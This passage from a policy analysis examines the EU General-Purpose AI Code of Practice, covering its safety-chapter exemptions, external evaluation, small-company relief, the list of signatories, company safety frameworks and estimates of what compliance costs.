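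Campos expects developers to have very few specific things left to do for such models, but the listed exemptions are narrower than that. Developers must still identify the risks, run their own evaluations, decide whether the risks are acceptable and send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison. In practice, they can reuse much of the work on the reference model, so Campos may be roughly right about the amount of work left.

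For a smaller version of a model with the same training and safeguards, this mostly spares the company from repeating work. The benchmarks are a weak point because scores on small ones are noisy. On a test of 200 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 65% will, by chance, score no higher than one with 60% about one time in six. With 2,000 questions, that happens less than once in a thousand comparisons. Requiring all the scores to be equal or lower helps if the company runs several tests, but the chapter sets no minimum number of tests or questions.

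Benchmarks also don't measure price. A small model that writes fraudulent messages as well as a larger version, at a tenth of the cost, gets the same score and may do more harm. The company should notice this when it considers how the model could cause harm, but only if it looks at scale as well as ability.

It is also unclear whether a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one. If it can, ten successive models could each gain one percentage point, an increase small enough to ignore, and the last would be ten points above the only fully assessed model. Companies should have to compare every new model with that model.

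### Doing without an external evaluator

Gardhouse and colleagues say independent external evaluators play a key role in the chapter's risk assessment. Appendix 3.5 lets a company go without them in two cases, one of which is when the model qualifies as similarly safe. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises this as a model "already proven comparably safe", which overstates the requirement, since the conditions call for a comparison and an absence of known problems, not proof.

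In the other case, the company can rely on its own tests because it could not find a qualified evaluator to appoint. It must have looked early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and explain the failed search in the Model Report.

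Qualified evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and secure ways of handling information. They must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to access, and must not depend on the company financially. Few organisations meet all these requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that the small number of assessors may limit how much external evaluation happens. Some exemption is necessary because a shortage of biologists with security clearance and machine-learning skills could otherwise block a release indefinitely.

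But this exemption can remove a real check on even the most capable model on the market. The company also sets the terms of the search. If it offers a low fee, a short testing period and strict limits on publication, good evaluators may decline, and the search will count as failed. The allowance for uncertainty has no minimum size either, so a company could meet it by widening its safety margin from ten percentage points to eleven. Publishing the terms of the call, and telling the AI Office who declined and why, would take almost no effort and make a half-hearted search much easier to spot.

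Even when a company finds an outside evaluator, the test may not be a good one. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators typically get limited access, information and time, and the Code does not clarify what "appropriate" access means. The paper proposes a set of access levels. More access helps evaluators find dangerous abilities they would otherwise miss, and it reduces false alarms that could delay a harmless model. Companies would therefore have some reason to want it, although the paper acknowledges that supporting outside evaluators could strain their staff.

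### When the reference model was badly tested

Suppose a developer released model A in May 2025, before the Code existed. The developer tested A's knowledge of biology with multiple-choice questions and hired no outside testers. A can guide a novice through the problems of growing a dangerous virus, but nobody has noticed. In 2027 the developer releases model B, which has the same safeguards and benchmark scores as A.

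Model A can serve as the reference model because it reached the market in time. The developer must also have no reasonable grounds to believe that A's risks are unacceptable, but a developer that tested A badly is unlikely to have found such grounds. It then correctly finds that model B is no more dangerous than A. B therefore reaches the market without outside evaluators, free access for researchers or a public summary, which were the most likely ways for someone else to discover a problem the developer missed.

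Weak checks on earlier models are a realistic concern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one provider's framework 10% for third-party replication of its evaluations. The framework did not mention replication, only that the company might use additional external evaluators if needed. The company may do more than it wrote down, but the framework gives little assurance that outsiders had repeated its tests.

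The developer's own evaluations of B might still reveal the danger in both models, since B needs state-of-the-art tests and a multiple-choice quiz from 2025 would be unlikely to still count as "appropriate". The Act also requires A to comply by 2 August 2027 if it is still on the market. While A remains available, B arguably gives an attacker little that is new, but this no longer holds if the developer withdraws A or if B is so cheap that far more people use it.

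If model A loses its status as a safe reference model, the developer has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped for model B. The six months apply only to the skipped duties. If the developer no longer considers model B's risk acceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or fix the model without waiting for the six months to end.

Newer reference models are safer to rely on because they have completed the full assessment, although the AI Office only has to have received the Model Report, not approved it. The two exemptions from external evaluation can also combine. If a developer found no evaluator for its first model, that model still seems able to serve as a reference, and later models can skip outside testing because they resemble it. An entire family of models could then reach the market without any outside testing. The Code could prevent this by accepting a model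 as a reference for a risk only if an outside evaluator has tested it for that risk. One study per family would be enough, so the developer would keep nearly all of the savings.

### Security exemptions and alternative methods

A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters anyone can download. This can save the company a great deal of money, because it can skip measures such as background checks and the register of every copy. The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. It will cover more models as open ones improve.

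Still, "inferior" is hard to apply to a model that is worse in general but better at one dangerous task, such as finding software flaws. The exemption should not cover such a model. The security measures also protect against sabotage, for example by requiring companies to check training data for signs of tampering. An attacker could still have reason to secretly alter a model that hospitals use, even if a better one is available for download. It would make more sense for the exemption to drop only the protections against theft. Article 55 still requires adequate cybersecurity, so a careful company would keep the other protections even if the Code exempted it from them.

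Companies that remain under the commitment can introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. Throughout the chapter, companies may also use more efficient methods if they demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes", so in principle this flexibility does not remove any checks.

Writing that justification also takes work. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the final Code reduced the detail on what belongs in a Framework and left "a lack of clarity". A large developer can pay lawyers and engineers to resolve the uncertainty, but a small one might prefer a checklist. The measure on responsibility for risk suits both, since it describes one arrangement that counts as compliance and lets companies choose another. Writing more measures that way would make compliance cheaper without weakening it.

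### Small companies

The chapter provides for "simplified ways of compliance" for small and medium-sized companies, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees, and for small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750. To qualify, both groups must also stay within financial limits. The introduction suggests that they may be exempt from some reporting commitments, but no commitment fully exempts them. This was the position before legislators added further relief for small companies in 2026.

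As its main concession, the Code lets a small company "reduce the level of detail" in its Model Report as far as its size and capacity make this necessary. This could save a lot of work for a company with two safety researchers. But the company's model may be as dangerous as a large company's, and the AI Office probably knows less about a small company already. The company should shorten the descriptive parts first and keep the test results, which it needs for its own decisions anyway.

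The rules on responsibility are also simpler for small companies. One board member can oversee risk instead of a committee, and the board can review the company's risk management itself instead of relying on an internal auditor. Neither change weakens oversight much in a company of 100 people, where a committee would probably know no more than one attentive director. In a large company that uses the chapter's model arrangement, the executive who monitors risk cannot also run research or product development. The version for small companies drops this separation, which matters more than the other two changes because the head of product could then monitor the product's risks. A small company could keep the separation at no extra cost by giving the job to the head of finance.

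A small company that struggles to find external evaluators, or to give researchers access after launch, can contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources". This help is not guaranteed, so a company cannot rely on it when budgeting. The Copyright chapter has only a general principle that measures should be proportionate to a provider's size, as reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs.

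### Companies that modify someone else's model

The simplest way to limit a burden is to leave companies out of scope. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computing power the original took, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

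The European Commission says in its FAQ that developers who modify a model become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", so most can build on existing models without an excessive burden. Thousands of companies adapt models to write legal letters or answer customers in Estonian. Making each of them assess the risk of biological weapons would create a huge amount of paperwork and improve safety very little. A company that does become a provider by modifying a model with systemic risk takes on the safety duties for the modified version.

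Computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's danger. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 24 trillion tokens takes just over 10^25 FLOP. Training it further on 10 million tokens, perhaps enough to remove many of its refusals, takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the amount that would make the modifier a provider.

The chapter partly compensates by requiring the original developer to build safeguards that withstand this kind of retraining. But the developer cannot foresee every modification, and no one can reliably stop people from retraining a model they have downloaded. A requirement to send the AI Office a short notice before releasing a version with its safeguards deliberately removed would affect few legitimate companies.

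The chairs also wanted to narrow the upper tier. In their statement, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They recommended updating the threshold, considering measures other than computing power, and giving providers a quick and reliable way to contest their classification. Campos reports that chairs had publicly suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Contesting a classification currently offers limited relief. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a cautious provider has to comply while it waits for a decision.

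### Three models compared

The table compares three models above 10^25 FLOP whose providers have all signed the chapter. The first, a large developer's most capable new model, has no suitable reference model. The second, a smaller variant from the same developer, qualifies as similarly safe on every risk. The third, from a company with 120 employees, is that company's first large model and is weaker than the best model available for download.

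| Duty | Large developer's top model | Its smaller variant | Small company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Full | Shares the developer's Framework | Full |
| Risk identification and internal tests | Full | Required, but can reuse valid work on the top model | Full |
| External evaluation before launch | Required unless the search fails | None | Required unless the search fails; can ask the AI Office for help |
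| Free access for outside evaluators after launch | Required | None | Required; can ask the AI Office for help |
| Decision on acceptable risk, and safeguards | Full | Full | Full |
| Security commitment | Full | Full, unless a downloadable model is more capable | Exempt, but Article 55 still applies |
| Model Report | Full detail | Must justify the comparison; may share a report with the top model | Less detail where size makes this necessary |
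| Six-monthly update | Required, unless nothing has changed or a more capable model is due within a month | None, but material changes still require an update | Same as for the top model |
| Responsibility for risk | Board committee and a separate monitoring executive, or a suitable alternative | Same as for the top model | One board member and one executive are enough |
| Incident reports | Full | Full | Full |
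| Public summary of the Model Report | Where necessary | None | Where necessary |

The small company gets relief on security and paperwork, but it has to arrange external evaluation for a model that is probably less dangerous than the large developer's variant. It has no earlier model of its own to use as a reference. It could try to use an open model, but besides the parameters it would need whatever else a full assessment requires, such as details of how that model's developer trained it.

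The most valuable exemption in the chapter therefore mainly helps developers that already have a family of models. The AI Office could correct this by having outside experts thoroughly assess one or two open models and publishing enough about them for any company to use them as references. A small developer could then show with a few days of benchmarking that its model adds no material risk, and the comparison would rest on better evidence than exists for many models released before the Code.

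## Who signed, who refused, and what a signature gives

The Code's commitments and exemptions apply only to companies that sign it. The European Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, just before the Act's duties on models took effect. There was no formal deadline, and companies can still sign.

On 1 August the Commission published its opinion that the Code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board, which represents the EU's governments, reached the same conclusion in its own assessment. Providers needed this approval before they could rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI had made its signature conditional on that approval.

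The Commission's opinion noted the lack of performance indicators but accepted the reporting commitments as adequate for now. The Commission was hardly neutral, since its own AI Office had organised the drafting. Rejecting the Code would also have left providers without guidance one day before their duties began.

### The list and how it has changed

The European Commission publishes the list of signatories, which currently looks like this:

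| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code (21) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Other large developers not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek |

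The list of signatories became shorter in 2026. An older copy of the European Commission page lists 28 full signatories. Adding xAI gives 29, the same number that the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) counted in February. Eight small organisations have since disappeared from the list: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta has joined, and no large developer has left.

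The Commission's page gives no reason for the eight departures. Signatories may withdraw at any time, so some may have left because compliance took too much work. But the Commission also lets "potential future" providers sign, and some of the eight may never have had a model that the Act covers. Only the first explanation would be evidence of the burden on small companies. The Commission could resolve the question by publishing the reasons on its website.

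Not all the companies that signed were enthusiastic. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports Google's warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. Shortly before signing, Mistral had joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act, which the Commission refused. Anthropic, by contrast, praised the Code's "flexible safety standards". OpenAI devoted most of its announcement to data centres, government partnerships and other plans for Europe, and noted that EU countries are among its largest markets. A company that hopes to sell to European governments has a commercial reason to sign, regardless of its opinion of the Code.

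### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He also argued that it could slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies, as The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports.

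Meta's complaint about scope has some basis, because the Code's commitment to external evaluation goes further than Article 55. But Meta could have signed the other two chapters, so its objection must have been wider. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker. Terms such as "appropriate" leave room for dispute, but a company that refuses the Code has to rely on the statute, which is even vaguer.

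xAI took the opposite view of the chapters from what their cost would suggest. It accepted the Safety and Security chapter, by far the most demanding of the three, and rejected the two that a 20-person company could manage. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), it called requirements outside the safety provisions "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. This is hard to credit as a complaint about the Model Documentation Form, most of which takes hours or days to fill in. It makes more sense for copyright, where a promise about crawling limits the data a company can collect. In any case, xAI still has to meet the Act's documentation and copyright duties, and must show by its own means that it does.

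Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed, so the AI Office has less information about some of the most widely downloaded models. The Act still applies to these companies when they place a model on the EU market, but they have not promised the Office a Framework in the Code's format.

### What the Commission offers in return

The Commission promises signatories less administrative burden, more legal certainty and more trust. These benefits would come mainly from its enforcement policy, which for signatories will concentrate on checking whether they follow the Code. A signatory therefore knows which questions to expect and can prepare the answers once. A non-signatory has to report and justify its own measures, and will probably face more questions.

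Signatories also got some leniency at the start. If they had not carried out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would "consider them to act in good faith" and help them catch up. The Commission gave the sensible example of cybersecurity, since a company cannot screen its staff and track every copy of a model's parameters within a few weeks. The benefit was limited, because the Commission could not enforce the duties against anyone until August 2026. The Commission also justified the leniency by saying that the Code was new, a reason that weakens as the Code ages.

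The leniency reduced safety, because a model was easier to steal while its developer's security measures were unfinished. A one-page list of unfinished measures and completion dates, sent to the AI Office, would have shown officials which companies were furthest behind. The list would have needed to be confidential, because publishing it would mostly have helped thieves.

The last benefit is a seat on the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The taskforce coordinates on guidance, technical developments and research. It first met on 30 January 2026, and its members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*). Its fourth meeting, on 17 July, dealt with the safety and copyright chapters (CADE, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*).

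The Taskforce can reduce the burden considerably. If ten companies are unsure what counts as adequate access for an outside evaluator, one answer from the Office saves each of them from having its lawyers work it out. But the Taskforce also brings together the regulator and the companies whose views help define best practice, and they could settle on an undemanding interpretation without anyone from outside the industry objecting. The Office should publish any interpretation it gives the group. Non-signatories could then use it to comply, and researchers could point out where it is too weak.

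### Does signing give a presumption of conformity?

Many commentators say that signing the EU's code gives a provider a presumption of conformity. CSET described the presumption as a strong incentive to sign, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* makes the same claim. Technology's Legal Edge and the European Parliament's research service say that signing does not give this presumption.

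Signing the Code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity. The law reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, and under the Code's terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Adhering to the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, as following a harmonised standard does, but the two are easy to confuse. The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, and its promise to focus on signatories' adherence may work much like a presumption in everyday supervision. The difference matters in a dispute. Suppose a signatory tests a model for biological risks in a way that seems to satisfy the Code, and the AI Office later decides that the test was too weak for Article 55. If the company had followed a harmonised standard covering that test, the Office would have to presume that it complied and then rebut that presumption.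 Under the Code, the company's adherence is one piece of evidence among others.

The Commission can also change its enforcement policy without amending the law, and a national court hearing a copyright claim does not have to follow that policy. Breaking a commitment in the Code does not automatically violate the Act. A signatory that gives the Office its Framework after eight business days instead of five has missed the Code's deadline, but Article 55 contains no such deadline.

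A company that signs the Code knows which document the regulator will use, but it may struggle to know what that document requires, even if it wants to follow it exactly. In October 2026, more than a year after the Code appeared, the European Commission published a report on how to interpret Commitment 8, which covers responsibility for risk. The report analyses the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rules, as a court would, and finds that the measure on who is responsible for what most needs clarification.

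### Is the Code really voluntary?

A company can legally refuse to sign. Still, the OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) classes the Code as a "co-regulatory instrument". And interface, a think tank, expects the Code to be the practical route for most providers because the alternatives may attract greater scrutiny.

Critics can make a good case that companies are only partly free to refuse the Code. No harmonised standard is available, so a company that refuses must design its own method of compliance, and the suggested gap analysis then compares that method with the Code. This is most troubling where the Code goes further than the statute. If the AI Office treats the lack of an outside evaluator as a failing, a non-signatory ends up with a duty that it never accepted and no legislature adopted.

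Defenders of the Code can reply that the Act created the need to prove compliance, and that a regulator would have to ask a company about its methods even without the Code. A gap analysis requires the company to give an explanation, which may be that its own method works better. Signing is also a limited commitment, because signatories can leave, they can choose which chapters to sign, and the Commission will invite them to sign any revised text instead of binding them automatically.

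I find the defence more convincing for a large developer. Meta has the lawyers and engineers to justify its own approach, and it refused to sign despite the threat of extra questions. A small company with a model in the upper tier has much less choice, because designing and defending its own method could take more staff than following the Code. The question matters less for small companies in the lower tier, since they would have to write most of the same documentation under Article 53 anyway.

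The right to leave also gives the largest signatories some bargaining power. The Code would lose much of its value without Google or OpenAI, so officials may hesitate to put much pressure on them. But a company that left during a dispute would still have to comply with the Act, and would probably face closer scrutiny. Signing does not prevent scrutiny either. In November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

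The AI Office can keep the Code voluntary by judging a non-signatory's methods against Article 55 rather than the Code. A company that tests its own model might, for example, satisfy the Office by giving officials the raw results and the tools to repeat the tests. This would preserve the safety benefit of an outside check without requiring the company to follow the Code's method for one.

### What companies published in the first year

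Several developers already had safety frameworks when they signed. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared these frameworks with the Code and listed versions from Anthropic and OpenAI that predated the Code's final text. The xAI version was dated 20 August 2025, three weeks after the company decided to sign, and the Google DeepMind version was dated 22 September. Meta had updated its framework on 14 July, four days before refusing to sign the Code.

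OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises the Framework the company has to write under the Code. It also serves as the framework that California law requires, so OpenAI doesn't have to write a second document. It sets out three tiers of ability for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second tier for weapons if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is a good choice because if OpenAI compared each model with the latest competing models, the standard would slip as all of them became more dangerous.

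The summary has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and considers monitoring after release more useful than testing before it. This view has some merit, because an influence operation depends on thousands of accounts and messages that a laboratory test cannot easily reproduce. But the Code requires measurable tiers for all four mandatory risks, so the summary appears not to meet the requirement unless the full Framework includes them. OpenAI also writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts, whereas the Code requires external evaluation unless an exemption applies.

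OpenAI publishes details of its risk assessments in system cards when it launches models. The cards are a reasonable substitute for separate summaries of its Model Reports, although readers cannot tell what else the full reports contain.

It is unclear how much OpenAI changed because of the Code. In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (31 July 2026), OpenAI says it has strengthened its approach to safety, security and transparency in line with the EU framework. Most of its examples, such as system cards, its network of outside testers and its published rules for model behaviour, also appeared in its announcement a year earlier. The main addition is the new framework. The statement does not mention copyright. If OpenAI was already doing most of what the Code requires, signing required little extra work and improved safety only slightly.

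### How good are the published frameworks?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by SaferAI, scored 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Both the highest scorer, Anthropic (34%), and the lowest, Cohere (8%), had signed the Code. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

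These scores are low partly because the researchers compared the companies with industries that have managed risk for decades. The scores also reflect written promises, which may differ from what companies do. But some of the gaps are in areas the Code covers directly. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without tying them to a measurable condition. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only four mentioned anything like an executive risk officer. Appointing one costs little compared with a biology study, so companies have less excuse for this gap than for weak methods of measuring risk.

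By the summer of 2026 the documents had become fuller. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published more complete frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached. The institute's reviewers still found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who decides. They gave the following grades:

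| Company | Position on the Code | Safety framework | Overall grade | Overall grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed (as Google) | C | C | C |
| Meta | Refused | C- | D+ | D |
| xAI | Signed one chapter | D | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | D- | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | Not signed | D- | D- | D |
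| DeepSeek | Not signed | F | F | D |
| Mistral | Signed | F | F | Not graded |

Meta was the only company whose overall grade rose, and its framework got a better grade than xAI's and Mistral's. A signature is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a company's safety work. The grades do not show that the Code failed, because nobody knows how the signatories would have behaved without it. The overall grade also covers matters outside the Code, including a new indicator on military use.

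Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger limit. Some made a pause depend on what competitors do. Three of the four had signed the Code, which includes a promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable, but each company sets its own limit, so it can loosen that limit and still claim to keep the promise.

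The reviewers who gave Mistral an F recommended that it publish a full safety framework, but the Code requires signatories to send the full document only to the AI Office. If Mistral has a model in the upper tier, the AI Office may hold a framework that the reviewers could not see. The AI Office could publish the dates when it received each signatory's Framework and Model Reports. This would create no work for companies and reveal no trade secrets, and outsiders could at least tell whether a company is keeping its Framework private or has not written one.

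## What compliance costs, and how well the estimates hold

The cost figures most often quoted for the AI Act come from studies of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Few people who quote the figures mention this, and some have since wrongly used them in discussions of general-purpose models.

### Hours, wages and firms

Officials usually estimate administrative burden with the Standard Cost Model, a method that began in the Netherlands. The Commission and nearly all EU governments now use some version of it. The basic calculation is:

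yearly burden = hours per task × hourly wage × number of firms × times per year

Suppose 50 providers each update a form four times a year, each update takes ten hours, and an hour of staff time costs €32. The burden is 10 × 32 × 50 × 4, or €64,000 a year for the whole industry. For substantive compliance costs, analysts add equipment, outside services and new staff, then subtract "business as usual" costs, which the firms would have incurred without the law.

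Estimates of the hours firms spend on compliance come from interviews or standard tables. The German government's tables list typical times for activities such as filling in forms and holding internal meetings, at several levels of difficulty. All the estimates are for a "normally efficient" firm, so they exclude the extra time a firm spends if it struggles to understand the rules.

The method makes every assumption visible, so critics can replace a number they dispute and recalculate the total. It works best for predictable tasks, such as filling in a form, which will take most companies roughly the same time. A biology study is harder to estimate because it can take three weeks or three months, depending on what the testers find.

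It also ignores the irritation that rules cause, the revenue a company loses while it waits to launch, and any benefit of the rules. According to the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, an analysis limited to compliance costs cannot show whether small firms suffer more than large ones, whether customers end up paying, or whether people trust AI products more.

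### Where the 17% comes from

The claim that the AI Act adds 17% to the cost of AI comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). The Commission ordered the study from the research institute CEPS and two consultancies. They finished it in April 2021, when the proposed Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. They assumed that the rules would apply only to products sold to end users, which excludes developers who supply models to other companies.

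Their reference product was a custom AI system costing €170,000, a price they drew from guides on the websites of marketing and software firms. They estimated the yearly cost of five duties for one such system:

| Duty | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
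| Total | €29,277 |

The total is €29,277, or 17.2% of €170,000. Only €10,977 of it covers time spent on the listed tasks, about 343 hours at €32 an hour. The rest is €500 for data, €5,000 for security testing and €12,800 for a fifth of a full-time post.

Some of these inputs look too low. The €32 wage is an average for the whole information and communication sector, and most experts at a workshop on the estimates objected that AI specialists earn more. Doubling it would raise the total to about €40,000, and the percentage from 17% to 24%. The study also budgets for 30 hours of outside security testing at €200 an hour, which comes to €6,000, not €5,000. But the 17% applies only to a company that does not already meet any of the requirements. After allowing for existing practice and for companies learning over time, Renda and colleagues expected costs to be about 36% lower by 2025.

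The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the study to claim that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. The second figure matches the sum of the study's upper estimates for 2021 to 2025, assuming that every AI system in the EU is high-risk and no company already meets any of the requirements. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), a response by the study's own team, called the result grossly exaggerated. The study had assumed that 10% of systems would be high-risk. With that share and the 36% reduction, its figures imply a cost of roughly €350 million to €730 million for the EU in 2025.

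A few weeks before that criticism, Ben Mueller, who wrote the think tank's report, had said in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) that the debate depends on how many systems count as high-risk. His point was fair, because the 10% was a guess. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* later classified 559 German AI start-ups and found that 25.4% had at least one high-risk product. It classed each start-up by its riskiest product, so the share of all products is probably lower. Even a 25% share would put the upper figure for 2025 below €2 billion.

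There is no reason to expect the same percentage for general-purpose models. An upper-tier training run costs at least about 300 times as much as the reference product, and many compliance tasks don't grow with the cost of training.

### The €400,000 bill and the German figures

The Center for Data Innovation also claimed that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000. CEPS suspects that the think tank added two of the study's figures, up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Such a system is a company's written procedures for designing, checking and correcting its products. Outside auditors inspect the system, and their fees make up a large part of the set-up cost.

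Renda and colleagues got these estimates from a health software expert at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees launching one medical device. They showed the numbers to a workshop, where six of the 11 respondents considered them the most realistic. An EU official told Tech Monitor that the €400,000 was the maximum for a company building its system from scratch, and that the example company was twice the size of the small business in the think tank's claim. For a company with 50 employees, the study estimated a first-year cost of €216,000 to €319,000.

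Commission staff thought it "misleading" to count the quality system, because most companies making AI systems already had one. This may be true of medical device makers, but it is less convincing for a new software company. For such a company, €216,000 is a large expense, though less than €400,000.

Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that the cost would cut profits by 40%. He subtracted €400,000 from the €1 million profit of a company with a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. But most of the €400,000 is a one-off cost, and maintenance in the second year would take about 7% of the same profit. Voss's "average" firm is also fairly big, since €10 million is the upper turnover limit for a small company in EU law.

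*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) repeats the figures without stating what they originally covered. It says that bringing some "AI systems and models" into compliance could cost as much as €400,000, and that the Act could add 17% to development costs. Providers of general-purpose models do not need a certified quality system under the Act, but a reader would naturally apply both numbers to a language model.

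Two German estimates also include costs that model providers don't have to pay. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article about the Code, reports that Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost of compliance for a high-risk system at roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year. The article doesn't explain which tasks or what size of company the office had in mind. Without the hours and wages behind it, the estimate can't be compared with the others and is a poor basis for policy. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece, cites a German AI Association estimate of €300,000 a year, including more than €200,000 for certification that model providers don't have to pay for.

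### What the largest developers already do

For models with systemic risk, Brundage estimated that compliance would take three extra employees. He wrote that the number might be higher, but "certainly not several dozen". The drafters later dropped the second draft's numerical targets, so the paperwork is probably lighter now. His estimate assumes that a company already manages major risks, which most of the relevant companies had voluntarily committed to do. If they keep those commitments, they would be doing much of the work anyway.

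One way to find out how much of the Code is new is to compare its measures with what companies have published about their own practice. Stelling and colleagues made this comparison in 2025 for the safety measures in a draft of the Code. Where several companies already describe a measure, a competitor cannot easily argue that it is impossible or ruinously expensive.

A company can fail to follow its published policy, and a vague policy may require little. For example, two days of testing by one engineer could satisfy a commitment to "rigorous testing" before each release. Companies may also do more than they publish, since they have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. Comparing documents can therefore underestimate the added cost for one company and overestimate it for another.

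Published policies also have obvious gaps, such as the internal audits that SaferAI's study found missing. If those companies had no internal audits in practice, a duty to have them is a new cost.

Business as usual is also hard to define once companies know that a law is coming. xAI dated its safety framework three weeks after it decided to sign the safety chapter, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the cost of writing it should count as voluntary or as a result of the Code. Several developers have also weakened their earlier pledges to pause, so they might not choose to do now everything they did voluntarily in 2025.

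When developers already do what a duty requires, the duty adds less cost but also less benefit. If every developer already tests for biological risks, a rule requiring those tests is nearly free, but it improves safety very little until a developer wants to stop testing. Companies therefore can't fairly argue both that they already do everything the Code asks and that it is a crushing expense, and the Code's supporters can't fairly claim both that it costs almost nothing and that it has transformed how companies behave.

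### A worked calculation

The following example compares a developer that spends €50 million on a training run, which is near the bottom of the upper tier, with one that spends €1 billion. The number of extra staff comes from Brundage. The hourly rates, taken from Renda and colleagues, are what European certification bodies charged for assessing medical devices. The other figures are assumptions that readers can replace.

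- **Extra staff for the Code:** three people at €300,000 a year each, including taxes and overheads, or €0.9 million.
- **Outside evaluation:** five specialists for each of the four mandatory risks, working 20 eight-hour days at €400 an hour, or €1.28 million.
- **Audit:** 500 hours at €300, or €150,000.
- **In-house testing:** one biology study with volunteers for €500,000, plus computing worth 1% of the training run.
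- **A safety and security team:** 20 people at €300,000, or €6 million.

| What the company already does | What it has to add | €50 million run | €1 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the Code's own paperwork | Extra staff | €0.9 million (1.8%) | €0.9 million (0.09%) |
| Tests its own models, but uses no outside evaluators or auditors | Extra staff, outside evaluation and audit | €2.3 million (4.7%) | €2.3 million (0.2%) |
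| No safety work | All five items | €9.3 million (19%) | €18.8 million (1.9%) |

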